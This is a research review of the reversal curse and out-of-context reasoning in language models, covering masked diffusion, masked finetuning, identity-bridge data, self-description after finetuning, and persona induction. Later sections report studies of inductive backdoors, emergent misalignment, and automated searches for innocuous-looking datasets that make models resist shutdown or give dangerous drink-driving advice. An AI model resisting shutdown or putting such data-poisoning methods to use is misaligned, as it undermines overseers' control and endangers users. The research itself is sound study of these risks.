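| LLaDA 8B | Masked diffusion | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B | Masked diffusion | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Autoregressive | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Autoregressive | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Autoregressive | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The gap between the diffusion and autoregressive models is large. This comparison is better than the Chinese poem test because all five models trained on the same facts in the same order. As with the poems, the diffusion models were weaker in the forward direction, where LLaDA scored between 77% and 92% and Qwen 3.5 scored at least 99%. Dream's developers built it from an autoregressive model, which Jeon and colleagues suggest might explain its uneven results.

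The celebrities are real people, so some of Llama's 15.9% may come from pretraining. The Qwen 3.5 result is also weak evidence about reasoning models. Jeon and colleagues included it as a reasoning-oriented model but limited every answer to 32 tokens, which is too few to list candidates and check them.

He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, ran a similar test on LLaDA and drew the opposite conclusion, that diffusion models still have the reversal curse. They trained it on 1,513 facts of the form "A's parent is B", first as statements and then as questions, and tried four wordings:

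| Question | Given and asked for | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | Child given, parent asked for | 92.0% |
| Whose child is A? | Child given, parent asked for | 24.5% |
| Who is B's child? | Parent given, child asked for | 46.7% |
| Whose parent is B? | Parent given, child asked for | 24.9% |

Jeon and colleagues reported 43.7% for LLaDA trained from child to parent, so the two groups' figures roughly agree. One group calls the result a mitigation compared with the near-zero scores of autoregressive models, while the other calls it a collapse compared with 92%.

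The second row is more surprising. The answer to "Whose child is A?" is the parent, as in training, yet LLaDA did worse on it than on one of the reverse questions. Changing the wording therefore lowered accuracy at least as much as changing the direction. When the training question was "A is whose child?", LLaDA answered "Who is B's child?" correctly only 0.3% of the time. A reverse score for this model means little without the wording of both the training text and the question.

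He and colleagues also found that in 27% of errors, the model got part of a name right and made up the rest. To fix this, they hid each name either completely or not at all during training, and added 200 facts stated in both directions and another 200 examples that spell out the inverse relation. Reverse accuracy rose from 46.7% to 49.8% on one wording and from 24.9% to 26.3% on the other. The added facts came from the same set of 1,513, so if the test included them, memorisation could explain these small gains.

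### Hiding words from an autoregressive model

Developers can get some of this benefit without building a diffusion model. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, finetuned Google's Gemma 3 4B with a method that Pan and colleagues proposed in 2025. Each training example contains a sentence with blanks, followed by the same sentence in full, and the loss is computed only on the full version. Given "BLANK composed Melodies", the model is trained to output "Hawthorne composed Melodies". It still predicts from left to right, but the title is already in its context when it predicts the name. The test prompts contain no blanks.

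They compared this with BERT, which reads in both directions and has only 340 million parameters. For a third dataset, made of bare symbols, they trained small models from scratch. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to zero on the reverse questions in these datasets.

| Dataset | Left-to-right model with masked copies | Model that reads in both directions |
|---|---|---|
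| Bare symbols (small models) | 99.5% | 100% |
| Comparisons of nonsense things | 16.7% | 60.2% |
| Invented celebrities | 45.0% | 86.4% |

BERT's 86.4% is more convincing than the 99% that Wu and colleagues reported in 2023, since BERT now had to produce the name and not just assign a label. However, the training data for both models gave many other facts in both orders, to teach them that the relations were reversible. Jeon and colleagues' models had no such examples, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. But these examples can't explain the success by themselves, because the next-token models had them too and failed.

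Coda-Forno and colleagues then made a single change, which was to never hide the source (the name that comes first in the training sentence), so the model never had to predict it from the rest. Reverse accuracy fell to 0% in all three datasets for both kinds of model. The model has to be trained to produce the name it will later have to give. Seeing the whole sentence and reading in both directions are evidently not enough.

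Another test supports the same point in the forward direction. A masked model was trained on sentences of the form "A > B", with the other parts hidden but never B. It scored 0% when asked to complete "A > BLANK", although B had been visible in every training example.

### One shared store or two separate entries

Coda-Forno and colleagues argue that even a model that answers both questions stores the forward and reverse directions as two separate entries rather than as one fact. Jeon and colleagues describe evidence shared by forward training and reverse questions. Much of the apparent conflict between these accounts comes from the word "forward".

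Coda-Forno and colleagues define the forward task as predicting "Melodies" from "Hawthorne" and the reverse task as predicting "Hawthorne" from "Melodies". For Jeon and colleagues, both tasks are to predict "Hawthorne" from "Melodies", and only the position of the blank differs. Both of their tasks use the same number, $Y_{A,B}$. Predicting "Melodies" from "Hawthorne" uses a different number, $Y_{B,A}$, and nothing in the one-layer model links the two. Their theory therefore also has two entries per fact, each usable from either position.

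This explanation also predicts the 0% scores. If "Hawthorne" is never the hidden word, training never makes the model more likely to predict it. The same applies to B in the experiment where B was always visible. On this reading, masked training gets around the reversal curse by training the model on both predictions from the same sentence, rather than by getting it to derive one from the other.

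The evidence that the trained models store a fact and its reverse as separate entries is weaker than the evidence from hiding words. For 20 facts, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the models' internal activity at the point where each model has to give its answer. The activity for a fact was far from the activity for its reverse. They then used a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the difference vector between a fact and its reverse from the difference vector between two other facts. The probe couldn't distinguish reversals from unrelated pairs in the left-to-right model trained with masked finetuning. In the model that reads both ways, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same source.

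But at that point the model is about to output "Melodies" in one case and "Hawthorne" in the other, so its activity should differ even if both answers came from one stored fact. The probe also detects only linear relationships, and Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that a more complicated mapping could exist. Their account of the details isn't quite consistent either. Based on the distances, they say the left-to-right model groups facts more strongly by subject, but after the probe they say the other model does.

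Jeon and colleagues' measurements on LLaDA and Dream have a similar weakness. During forward-only finetuning, the probability of the correct reverse answer rose, and the gradients for the forward and reverse questions pointed in broadly similar directions. That fits a shared store, but one would expect roughly the same of any two questions with the same correct answer, since both gradients make that answer more likely. Jeon and colleagues' proofs cover only the one-layer model and don't establish how high reverse accuracy will be.

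One result counts against the simplest form of the shared store. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", Coda-Forno and colleagues gave their models the false beginning "glon are more dangerous than". A model that had merely linked the two words should have answered "femp", and none did. In the one-layer formula, the relation word adds the same evidence for every pair, so the formula can't easily produce "femp" only when the relation is right. Larger models must be doing something more. Coda-Forno and colleagues concede that the behaviour could be called latent learning, and that whether the memories are separate is then an "implementation debate".

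A direct test would compare a model's internal activity on "BLANK composed Melodies" with its activity on "Melodies by BLANK", which has the same answer. If both prompts draw on the same stored fact, the two patterns of activity should be more similar than those for two questions about different facts.

### Adding sentences that contain no new information

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept ordinary next-token training and changed only the data. They borrowed the idea from the work on two-hop reasoning in which a model learns to map each linking entity to itself. For a couple called Alice and Bob, the training data are:

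| Question | Answer | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob | 6 |
| The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice | 1 |
| The name of Bob is? | Bob | 1 |

The test question is "The wife of Bob is?" Only the first line states a fact about the couple. Writing the second line does not require knowing who Alice's husband is, so this method differs from adding reversed facts.

If a model represents "Alice's husband" and "Bob" similarly, training on the second line effectively trains it to name Bob's wife. The first and third lines make this similarity more likely because they pair both phrases with the same answer. Ma and colleagues show that, for a one-layer model, the problem is mathematically equivalent to a form of out-of-context reasoning in which two subjects share one property and the model infers that they share another.

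They also prove that a one-layer model trained this way gives the right reverse answer the highest score. The proof relies on a known tendency of gradient descent. Among all the weight matrices that fit the data, training tends towards one with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values and is low when the rows of the matrix resemble each other. A stripped-down case with one couple shows the effect. Let the columns stand for the name in the question and the rows for the name in the answer, with Alice first and Bob second, and let $x$ be the weight from Bob to Alice:

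$$W_{\text{forward only}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & x \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{with bridge}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The nuclear norm of the first matrix is $1 + |x|$, which is smallest at $x = 0$, so the model learns nothing about Bob's wife. The second matrix has extra 1s because the model also learns to map each name to itself. Its nuclear norm is $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.24, at $x = 0$ but 2 at $x = 1$. The solution with the smallest nuclear norm now includes the reverse link, even though that link is not in any training example.

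The full proof makes two generous assumptions. It fixes the model's attention, and it represents "wife" as the exact negative of "husband", so the model starts with the two relations encoded as opposites. Ma and colleagues justify the second assumption by noting that relations often correspond to consistent directions in real word representations.

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, finetuned on 100 random couples and, separately, on 100 parent-child pairs, reached about 50% reverse accuracy in both tasks, compared with zero after training on the forward facts alone. Guessing among 100 wives would score 1%.

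The result is fragile. When the plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" replaced the second line, the model learned to copy rather than reverse, and on about 60% of the questions it answered that the wife of Bob was Bob. Using fewer copies of the first line also lowered accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small during training. Name length mattered most. With numbers as names, the model scored nearly 100% when each name was one token long, but 10% when each was three tokens long.

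Every couple in the test had its own added lines in the training data, so it is still unknown whether a model trained this way would reverse a new fact that had no added lines.

### When a name has more than one token

The effect of name length fits an explanation that Wang and Sun (2025) had already proposed in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* They first trained GPT-2-style models on facts about invented entities, giving each entity its own input vector instead of a name. The models saw many facts in both directions and others in only one, and were then tested on the missing directions.

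Wang and Sun scored their models by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position in the model's ranking. A model scores 1 if it always ranks the right answer first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second. Models of 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.81 and 0.98, with ordinary next-token training and no reversed versions of the tested facts. Even their smallest training set had 2,500 entities in its two-way facts, far more than the 140 pairs from which Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer model had failed to learn the rule.

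Wang and Sun then gave every entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared by ten entities. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, regardless of the model's depth. They suggest two causes. The first is that a model represents an entity in its lower layers when reading its name and in its upper layers when about to write it, and nothing makes the two representations match. Balesni and colleagues gave a similar reason for failures on two-hop questions.

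The second cause is interference between similar names. If two entities $a$ and $b$ activate some of the same units, with activations $\alpha$ and $\beta$, a training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the representation of $a$ by

$$\Delta a = -\eta \lVert \alpha \rVert^2 \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta\,(\alpha^{\top}\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

The first term is what the model should learn about $a$. The second is a side effect of learning about $b$, and it grows with the overlap $\alpha^{\top}\beta$. Learning about Mary Stone would then also change what the model has stored about Mary Smith.

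To address the first cause, Wang and Sun built a model on JEPA, an architecture that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. The lower recognition module turns a name into a single vector, and the upper semantic module predicts the answer's vector instead of its words. Training rewards predictions that are closer to the right vector than to those of other entities in the same batch. An entity therefore has the same representation whether it appears in the question or the answer. The table shows mean reciprocal rank on the missing directions.

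| Size of semantic module | 1 recognition layer | 2 recognition layers | 3 recognition layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of layers | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.533 |
| 3 times as many | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| 6 times as many | 0.573 | 0.402 | 0.230 |

This comes closer than the other methods to a strict cure, because the model learned the rule from some facts and applied it to others it had seen in one direction only, without being trained to predict those in reverse. But performance declined in deeper models, falling to nearly zero when 20 entities shared each name token. Wider layers helped a little. A memory layer, which gives each name its own set of weights, helped much more, but only in combination with the JEPA design.

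Wang and Sun acknowledge that they built a lot into their method by hand. They had to know in advance where in the network the entity vectors would be, and the memory layer assumes that every entity has exactly one name. A real model has to recognize that "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" refer to the same person.

### Whether any of this works at frontier scale

None of these studies restored reversal in a frontier-scale model. The largest model any of them applied a remedy to was LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters. Nie and colleagues pretrained it on 2.3 trillion tokens, compared with 18 trillion for Qwen 2.5 7B, and they acknowledge that it is smaller than the leading models. The Gemma 3 model had 4 billion parameters, and the Llama model used by Ma and colleagues had 1 billion.

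Wang and Sun's paper includes two much stronger models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, only for comparison with its own small model. Each model had to work out an unknown number from up to about 6,500 simple statements such as "X plus Y equals Z". The small model, which was trained on the statements, did better than the two large ones, which had the statements in their prompts. This suggests that reversible memory could be useful, but the small model had been trained for exactly this kind of problem, and there were only 20 problems of each size.

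There is also little basis for extrapolating to larger models, because no study tried its remedy on several sizes of one pretrained model family. BERT did better than Gemma despite having less than a tenth as many parameters, but the two differ in many other ways. If extrapolated, Wang and Sun's results would suggest that adding depth makes reversal worse. However, they come from small networks trained on random names, and a large model may represent different entities far more distinctly.

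Masked finetuning and the identity bridge would be the easiest to try on a large model, since both work on existing autoregressive models. Masked finetuning doesn't require anyone to write sentences about each fact, though it roughly doubles the length of the training text. A fair trial would use long names, give every fact in one order only, and ask each reverse question in several wordings.

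## Inductive results across model families, 2025 to 2026

With few exceptions, autoregressive models have reversed facts only after training on reversed data or with a new training method. The inductive successes of 2024 required only ordinary finetuning, but nearly all of them came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Connecting the Dots* tested only one of its five tasks on another model family. Since then, some researchers have rerun some of those tasks on open models. Others have tested what models infer about themselves, or about who they are supposed to be, from training data that never states it.

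### Models that describe what they have learned to do

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues, again including Evans, finetuned models on choices between a safe option and a risky one, such as a certain small reward or a 50% chance of a large one. The training answers consistently took the risky option, but no label marked it as risky. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a finetuned model that answers "Risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition in choosing between lotteries. The hidden value here is a fact about the model's own behaviour, which the model has to infer from examples and put into words.

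*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three settings from that study on open models: the risky choices, learning to write code with security flaws, and a game called Make Me Say. In the game, the model has to get a person to say a target word without using the word itself or letting the person guess the aim. The table gives the share of replies in which the finetuned model correctly described what it had learned to do.

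| Training data | Model | Small adapter, one layer | Larger adapter, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 85% | 82% |
| Make Me Say, target word "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 66% | 72% |
| Make Me Say, target word "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 56% | 68% |

The adapters are LoRA's added weights. For a weight matrix $W$, they are the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer turns its input $x$ into

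$$h = \left(W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA\right)x,$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale and the rank $r$ sets how thin $A$ and $B$ are. If $W$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, but at rank 1 the two added matrices contain only 8,000 between them. The small adapter in the table has rank 1 and changes a single matrix in the model. Its scores are slightly flattering, because they come from whichever layer worked best in each setting. Even so, it takes very little training capacity to produce the effect, and it doesn't depend on the undisclosed method behind OpenAI's finetuning service.

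Bozoukov and colleagues give no scores for the models before finetuning, but another of their tests provides a rough substitute. They learned a fixed vector from one task, added it to Qwen's internal activity, and asked Qwen about the other task. Qwen described its code as insecure in 18% to 22% of replies when the vector came from risky choices, and called itself risk-seeking in 10% or 11% when it came from insecure code. The scores of 85% and 100% after finetuning are far higher. Vectors learned from risky choices made Qwen call itself risk-seeking at least 92% of the time, so the result on risky choices holds in two open families.

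Results were weaker on Make Me Say. One test question has the model choose from ten words the one it is trying to get the user to say, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time. Other questions call for a definition or a film title and have no obvious chance level. Because each row of the table pairs a task with a particular model, Gemma 2 27B may have done worse because the game is harder to describe than a taste for risk, or because of something about the model itself.

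The questions about risk are also easy because a model that now leans towards anything risky could correctly answer one like "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" without having worked out anything about itself. An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, is harder to pass this way because the models had to report a set of random numbers, which a general lean in one direction can't produce. They finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights, which set how much each attribute of an option should count. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing their own choices.

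Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) also tested GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, they finetuned it on data that causes emergent misalignment, a related effect in which narrow finetuning makes a model behave badly in general, and then on data that reverses it. The misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned models did, so the self-descriptions changed with the behaviour in both directions. It is less clear that the models were reporting on their own behaviour, since a model that has become hostile might call itself harmful just because it is hostile.

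### Unnamed cities and functions in Gemma and OLMo

Direct reruns of the 2024 tasks are harder to find, and the two clearest are in papers about other questions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) uses the Locations and Functions tasks and the risky choices on Google's Gemma 3 12B. As in 2024, the model has to identify an unnamed city or function.

*Connecting the Dots* had tested these two tasks only on OpenAI's models. The Gemma study was meant to explain the generalisation, which it traces to a steering vector, but it also showed that the effect occurs in Gemma. The Gemma model was much smaller than the models OpenAI offered for finetuning in 2024, if those were as large as people supposed.

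Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, ran both tasks on OLMo 3, whose developers have released checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals during pretraining. They finetuned a series of checkpoints on the same data. The ability appeared and disappeared over the course of pretraining rather than steadily improving. A checkpoint could name the hidden city or function after finetuning, a later one could fail, and a still later one could succeed again. Each result was an average over four random seeds, so a single unlucky run doesn't explain the swings.

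The same pattern appeared in tests that used only prompts, which take less compute to run. In one, the prompt contained worked sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that broke the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 solved the last sum 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Ordinary benchmark scores stayed stable over the same period. One further training step barely changed the model's answers, even at a high learning rate, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them.

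Those checks make noise an unlikely explanation for the prompt-based results and, by analogy, for the finetuning results. If performance does vary widely during pretraining, a single rerun is weaker evidence, because a failure after finetuning one released model could reflect where its pretraining happened to stop. But Wen and colleagues left out the later stages of training that a released model goes through, and nobody knows whether the variation on these tasks persists after them.

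### Naming a chatbot from its behaviour

*Out-of-Context Abduction* reused the invented chatbots from 2023 but reversed the direction of inference. In the original experiment, the prompt named Pangolin and the model had to answer in German. In the new one, the model saw replies in German and had to infer that the chatbot was Pangolin.

The researchers, based mainly at Lancaster University, finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on descriptions of Pangolin and two other chatbots. Albatross also dates from 2023, but in this study it answers only with an incorrect "yes" or "no". Axolotl, invented for this study, uses words that begin with vowels. The descriptions contained no examples of these behaviours. Each test prompt contained a conversation in which the assistant behaved like one of the three chatbots, followed by a question such as "What's your name and what do you do?" Each condition used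 100 different conversations.

GPT-4o identified only one of the three chatbots, Pangolin. After one or more German replies, it gave that name at least 84% of the time and the next most common name, Axolotl, less than 1% of the time. It failed to identify Albatross and Axolotl, and it was less likely to answer "Axolotl" after seeing that chatbot's vowel-heavy replies than after seeing no replies. GPT-4o-mini didn't identify any of the three. Both models were better at describing the behaviour they had just seen than at naming the chatbot.

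GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 84% of the time after seeing the German replies, but it already did so 49% of the time with no examples, so the replies raised the odds of that answer about fivefold. The control models, which were not trained on the descriptions, never identified themselves as any of the chatbots, but they were unlikely to do so without knowing the names. A model trained on the same names with the behaviours swapped, so that Axolotl replied in German, would be a more demanding control.

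Part of the difference between the chatbots could come from their names, since "Pangolin" can take fewer tokens to write than the other two. That wouldn't explain why GPT-4o also described Pangolin's behaviour more often than the others'. The reversal curse isn't the obstacle either, because some training questions gave the chatbot's name and asked about its behaviour, while others did the reverse. For example, one asked which chatbot suits people who want replies in German, and the answer was Pangolin.

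In a second experiment, the training data also included the examples. The researchers finetuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with more and more vowel-initial words, from just over 30% in the first round to more than 90% in the last. A copy that had first trained on the descriptions reached an average of 50% such words after four rounds, whereas a copy without them needed all seven. The first copy also called itself Axolotl more often at the start of this training. It did so most often in the second round, but by the sixth it did so less often than before it had seen any examples, even though it was using more vowel-initial words. The model may have been forgetting the descriptions. GPT-4o-mini showed no significant benefit from training on the descriptions.

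### Ninety facts about Hitler

In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues, again including Evans, applied the idea to historical figures in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They finetuned a model on questions and answers about Hitler's life, written in the first person. Each fact, such as a dog's name or a birthplace in Austria near the German border, was harmless and fitted many people. No answer named Hitler, but the finetuned model took on his identity, and its answers to unrelated questions also changed. Finetuning on another dataset, a list of outdated bird names, led a model to behave as if it were living in the 19th century.

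Berczi, Kim and colleagues, working in the winter 2026 round of the MATS fellowship, repeated the Hitler experiment on GPT-4.1 for *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They finetuned the model on 90 facts and then asked for its name, its parents' names, and the place and year of its birth. After two passes through the data, 71% of the answers matched Hitler, and after five passes 99% did. This is a clear success for inductive out-of-context reasoning, because the model had to combine the facts to identify the person and then recall details that weren't among them.

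The team also tried to talk the model out of it, by filling the prompt with answers typical of an AI assistant. They assume that finetuning and prompting add up on one scale of log-odds:

$$\log O(\text{persona} \mid \text{data}) = \text{prior} + \Delta_{\text{finetuning}} + \Delta_{\text{prompt}}.$$

If we treat the share of matching answers as the model's probability, 71% corresponds to log-odds of 0.9 and 99% to 4.6. A prompt that lowers the log-odds by 3 would then reduce the first model's share to 11% but the second's only to 83%. The measured effect was also smaller after more passes. The assistant-like answers restored 68% of the lost alignment score (a rating of how acceptable the answers to unrelated questions were) after two passes and 14% after five.

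But the simple sum can't fully explain the results. After one or two passes, the first four to eight assistant-like answers made the model more likely to answer as Hitler. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format triggered recall of the finetuning data before the content took effect. Format also mattered in a version where the facts carried special tags and the persona appeared only when the tags did. There, assistant-like answers with the tags cut the share of Hitler answers from 60% to 0%, while the same kind without tags raised it to 72%.

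Most of the team's other tests put the facts in the prompt and changed no weights. Llama 3.3 70B answered as Hitler about half the time after six facts and almost always after 15. Qwen3-Next 80B needed more facts, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant. Prompts about three American presidents produced responses consistent with those presidents 40% to 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues found something similar in OLMo 3 32B, which named Hitler from 90 facts about 90% of the time once it had trained on 2 trillion tokens. Its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as who his doctor was, varied between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next, but there were only five test questions per person, so each question accounts for 20 percentage points.

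Three of the original datasets produced essentially no change of persona when placed in the prompt, even with up to 90 examples of bird names, German cities or Israeli dishes. *Weird Generalization* made its claim about finetuning, so this is not a failed replication. *Connecting the Dots* had already found that GPT-3.5 could learn a hidden city from finetuning data yet fail to infer it from the same documents in its prompt. Likewise, the successes in the prompt show that Llama and Qwen can recognise the person, but leave open whether finetuning on the same facts would work as well in those families as it did in GPT-4.1.

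### Thousands of new datasets for Qwen and Llama

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) studied finetuning in small open models in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They built an automated search for new datasets with effects like those of the bird names, rather than rerunning that experiment. Each dataset has about 150 ordinary-looking prompts and replies. In one version of the search, a language model repeatedly edits a short description of a dataset, and the descriptions whose datasets score best are kept for the next round. The search targeted eight behaviours, including a 19th-century persona, resistance to being shut down, and giving dangerous advice about drink-driving.

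The search used Qwen3 1.7B and produced 6,575 datasets that made their target behaviour more common. Because the search kept what worked, this count is little evidence of how often ordinary data has side effects. As a more useful test, Ye and colleagues then finetuned five models not used in the search: Qwen3 at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 at 1 and 3 billion. Overall, 72% of the datasets had their effect in all five models. The share was 85% for the 19th-century persona and 55% for drink-driving.

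An effect counted if the behaviour became significantly more common after finetuning, even if the change was small, and many of the effects were modest. Because the comparison was with the unfinetuned model, some effects may also have come from finetuning in general rather than from the particular dataset. In one sample, two-thirds of the datasets made Qwen more likely to resist shutdown, whatever their target, and Ye and colleagues suspect that finetuning had only made it more likely to answer such questions instead of giving a disclaimer. A copy finetuned on neutral data would have been a better baseline. This matters less for the 19th-century persona, because being more likely to answer doesn't lead a model to get the century wrong.

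These effects may not all involve inference. A model can infer from old bird names the period when people used them, but in some of the new datasets, no reader could find a link between the data and the effect. Ye and colleagues had three versions of GPT-5.6 guess the target behaviour of each dataset from a list. When the guesses were right, 84% of the datasets worked in all five other models, but when all three were wrong, only 53% did. So the effects that carry over best between models tend to be those that a careful reader of the data could have predicted, as one would expect if they came from inference about the content. Machine learning researchers found the predictions hard. They named a behaviour that the dataset really caused in 63% of cases, where guessing would have scored 50%.

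Some datasets also lost their effect when Ye and colleagues finetuned the same model on them again, and they note that Betley, Cocola and colleagues had seen this with their own data. Inductive generalisation, which was unreliable in 2024, still varies from one finetuning run to the next.

### Failed replications and missing ones

The table lists the later tests by model. The rows marked "prompt only" don't count as out-of-context reasoning.

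| Result | Family and size | Outcome | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing its own risky choices | Gemma 2 9B | 100% of replies | Bozoukov and colleagues |
| Describing its own insecure code | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 82–85% | Bozoukov and colleagues |
| Describing its aim in Make Me Say | Gemma 2 27B | 56–72% | Bozoukov and colleagues |
| Rating its own harmfulness | GPT-4.1 (size undisclosed) | Follows behaviour both ways | Vaugrante and colleagues |
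| Locations and Functions | Gemma 3 12B | Effect present | *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* |
| Locations and Functions | OLMo 3 checkpoints | Comes and goes during pretraining | Wen and colleagues |
| Naming a chatbot from its behaviour | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (sizes undisclosed) | One chatbot of three for GPT-4o, none for mini | *Out-of-Context Abduction* |
| Hitler's identity from 90 facts | GPT-4.1 (size undisclosed) | 71% after two passes, 99% after five | Berczi and colleagues |
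| Hitler's identity, prompt only | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-Next 80B, GPT-OSS 120B | Works, with varying sensitivity | Berczi and colleagues |
| Bird names, German cities, Israeli dishes, prompt only | Models not itemised | No persona shift | Berczi and colleagues |
| 19th-century persona from new datasets | Qwen3 1.7B to 14B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | 85% of datasets work in all five other models | Ye and colleagues |

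Outright failures after finetuning are few. GPT-4o-mini could not name any of the chatbots, GPT-4o missed two of the three, some OLMo 3 checkpoints failed on cities and functions, and some of the new datasets lost their effect on retraining. None of these is a null result from repeating an original finetuning experiment on a finished model from another family.

The effect of size remains unclear. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini, and the Lancaster researchers attributed this to GPT-4o's presumably larger number of parameters. Over 90% of the new datasets worked in the two small Llama models and 82% in Qwen3 14B, but the search had selected the datasets using a small model, which may have favoured other small models. For emergent misalignment, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a strong size trend across 12 models, with consistent effects above 200 billion parameters and no consistent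 effects below 70 billion. That trend evidently doesn't carry over to self-description, where a 9-billion-parameter model scored 100%.

Nobody appears to have rerun Coins or Mixture of Functions on any later model, tried the chatbot-naming test outside OpenAI's family, or repeated the bird-name finetuning on a range of model sizes. Nor does anyone appear to have run Locations or Functions on several finished models of one family with the same data. Such results may exist unnoticed, since the Gemma and OLMo reruns were parts of papers on other subjects. Most of the open-model studies that describe their finetuning used LoRA, so it is unknown whether training all the weights would change the outcome. The newest models finetuned in these experiments date from 2025.

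Mixture of Functions is the most regrettable omission, because no label tied its clues together. The facts about Hitler share a link, since every answer is about "I", but a model trained on old bird names must work out the century without any name to attach it to. The 19th-century datasets are therefore the closest later evidence on unlabelled clues, but they show a change in how often a model behaves as if it lived in that period, a much weaker result than reliably stating a hidden fact.

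## Why inductive generalization appears in some setups and not in others

The inductive results mostly reappeared in later models, but the ability varied between pretraining checkpoints, finetuning runs and hidden facts. Two studies from 2025 tried to explain how finetuning changes models in these tasks. One found that finetuning often amounts to adding a single fixed vector to the model's activations. The other traced both correct and false inferences to the way training links properties that occur together.

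### What a small adapter adds

The reruns of Locations, Functions and the risky choices on Gemma 3 12B come from *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, by Atticus Wang, Joshua Engels and colleagues. They used LoRA adapters, which add the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, to a weight matrix. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a^\top$, so for an input $x$ the adapter adds

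$$\alpha BAx = \alpha\,(a^\top x)\,b.$$

The adapter adds the same direction $b$ for every input, and only the amount $a^\top x$ can vary. If that amount hardly varies, the adapter works like a steering vector, a fixed vector that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations.

Wang and colleagues trained a rank-64 adapter on a single layer. The adapter could have added a different mixture of 64 directions at every token. They ran the model on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar, and recorded the vector the adapter added at each of the last 20 tokens. In the risk, function and city tasks, nearly all of these vectors lay along one line. The comparison ignored sign, so the vectors could have pointed in opposite directions along that line, and it doesn't show that they were equally large.

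They then replaced the adapter with one fixed vector extracted from its outputs. On Functions, the vector worked about as well as the adapter in the early layers, though less consistently. A vector trained from scratch, with the model's weights frozen, matched or outperformed the adapters on all three tasks.

Bozoukov and colleagues repeated this on two more of the self-description tasks. The table gives the share of replies in which the model correctly described what it had learned to do.

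| Task | Rank-1 adapter | Vector extracted from the adapter | Vector trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 85% | 76% | 87% |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | 56% | 53% | 61% |

A rank-1 adapter can only add one direction, so the informative part of this result is that a constant amount of it is enough.

The term "constant" needs some qualification for cities and functions. Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the tokens of the label, such as "City 12345", and each vector represented one city or one function. The GPT-3.5 models in *Connecting the Dots* learned five cities or 19 functions at once, so finetuning must have changed them in a way that depended on the label.

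### Why a vector trained on gambles changes other answers

Let $s_p(h)$ be the model's score for a risky answer minus its score for a safe one, where $p$ is the prompt and $h$ is the internal activity at some layer. Adding a small vector $v$ changes the score to roughly

$$s_p(h+v) \approx s_p(h) + \nabla s_p(h)\cdot v.$$

The gradient $\nabla s_p(h)$ is the direction in which the score for that prompt rises fastest. If the same direction affects both which gamble the model picks and how it describes its attitude to risk, then a vector trained on gambles will change the self-description too. Suppose the model's score for calling itself risk-seeking starts at −1, which is a probability of 27%. If the vector raises the score by 3, the probability rises to 88%, even though no training example included a question about the model's attitude to risk.

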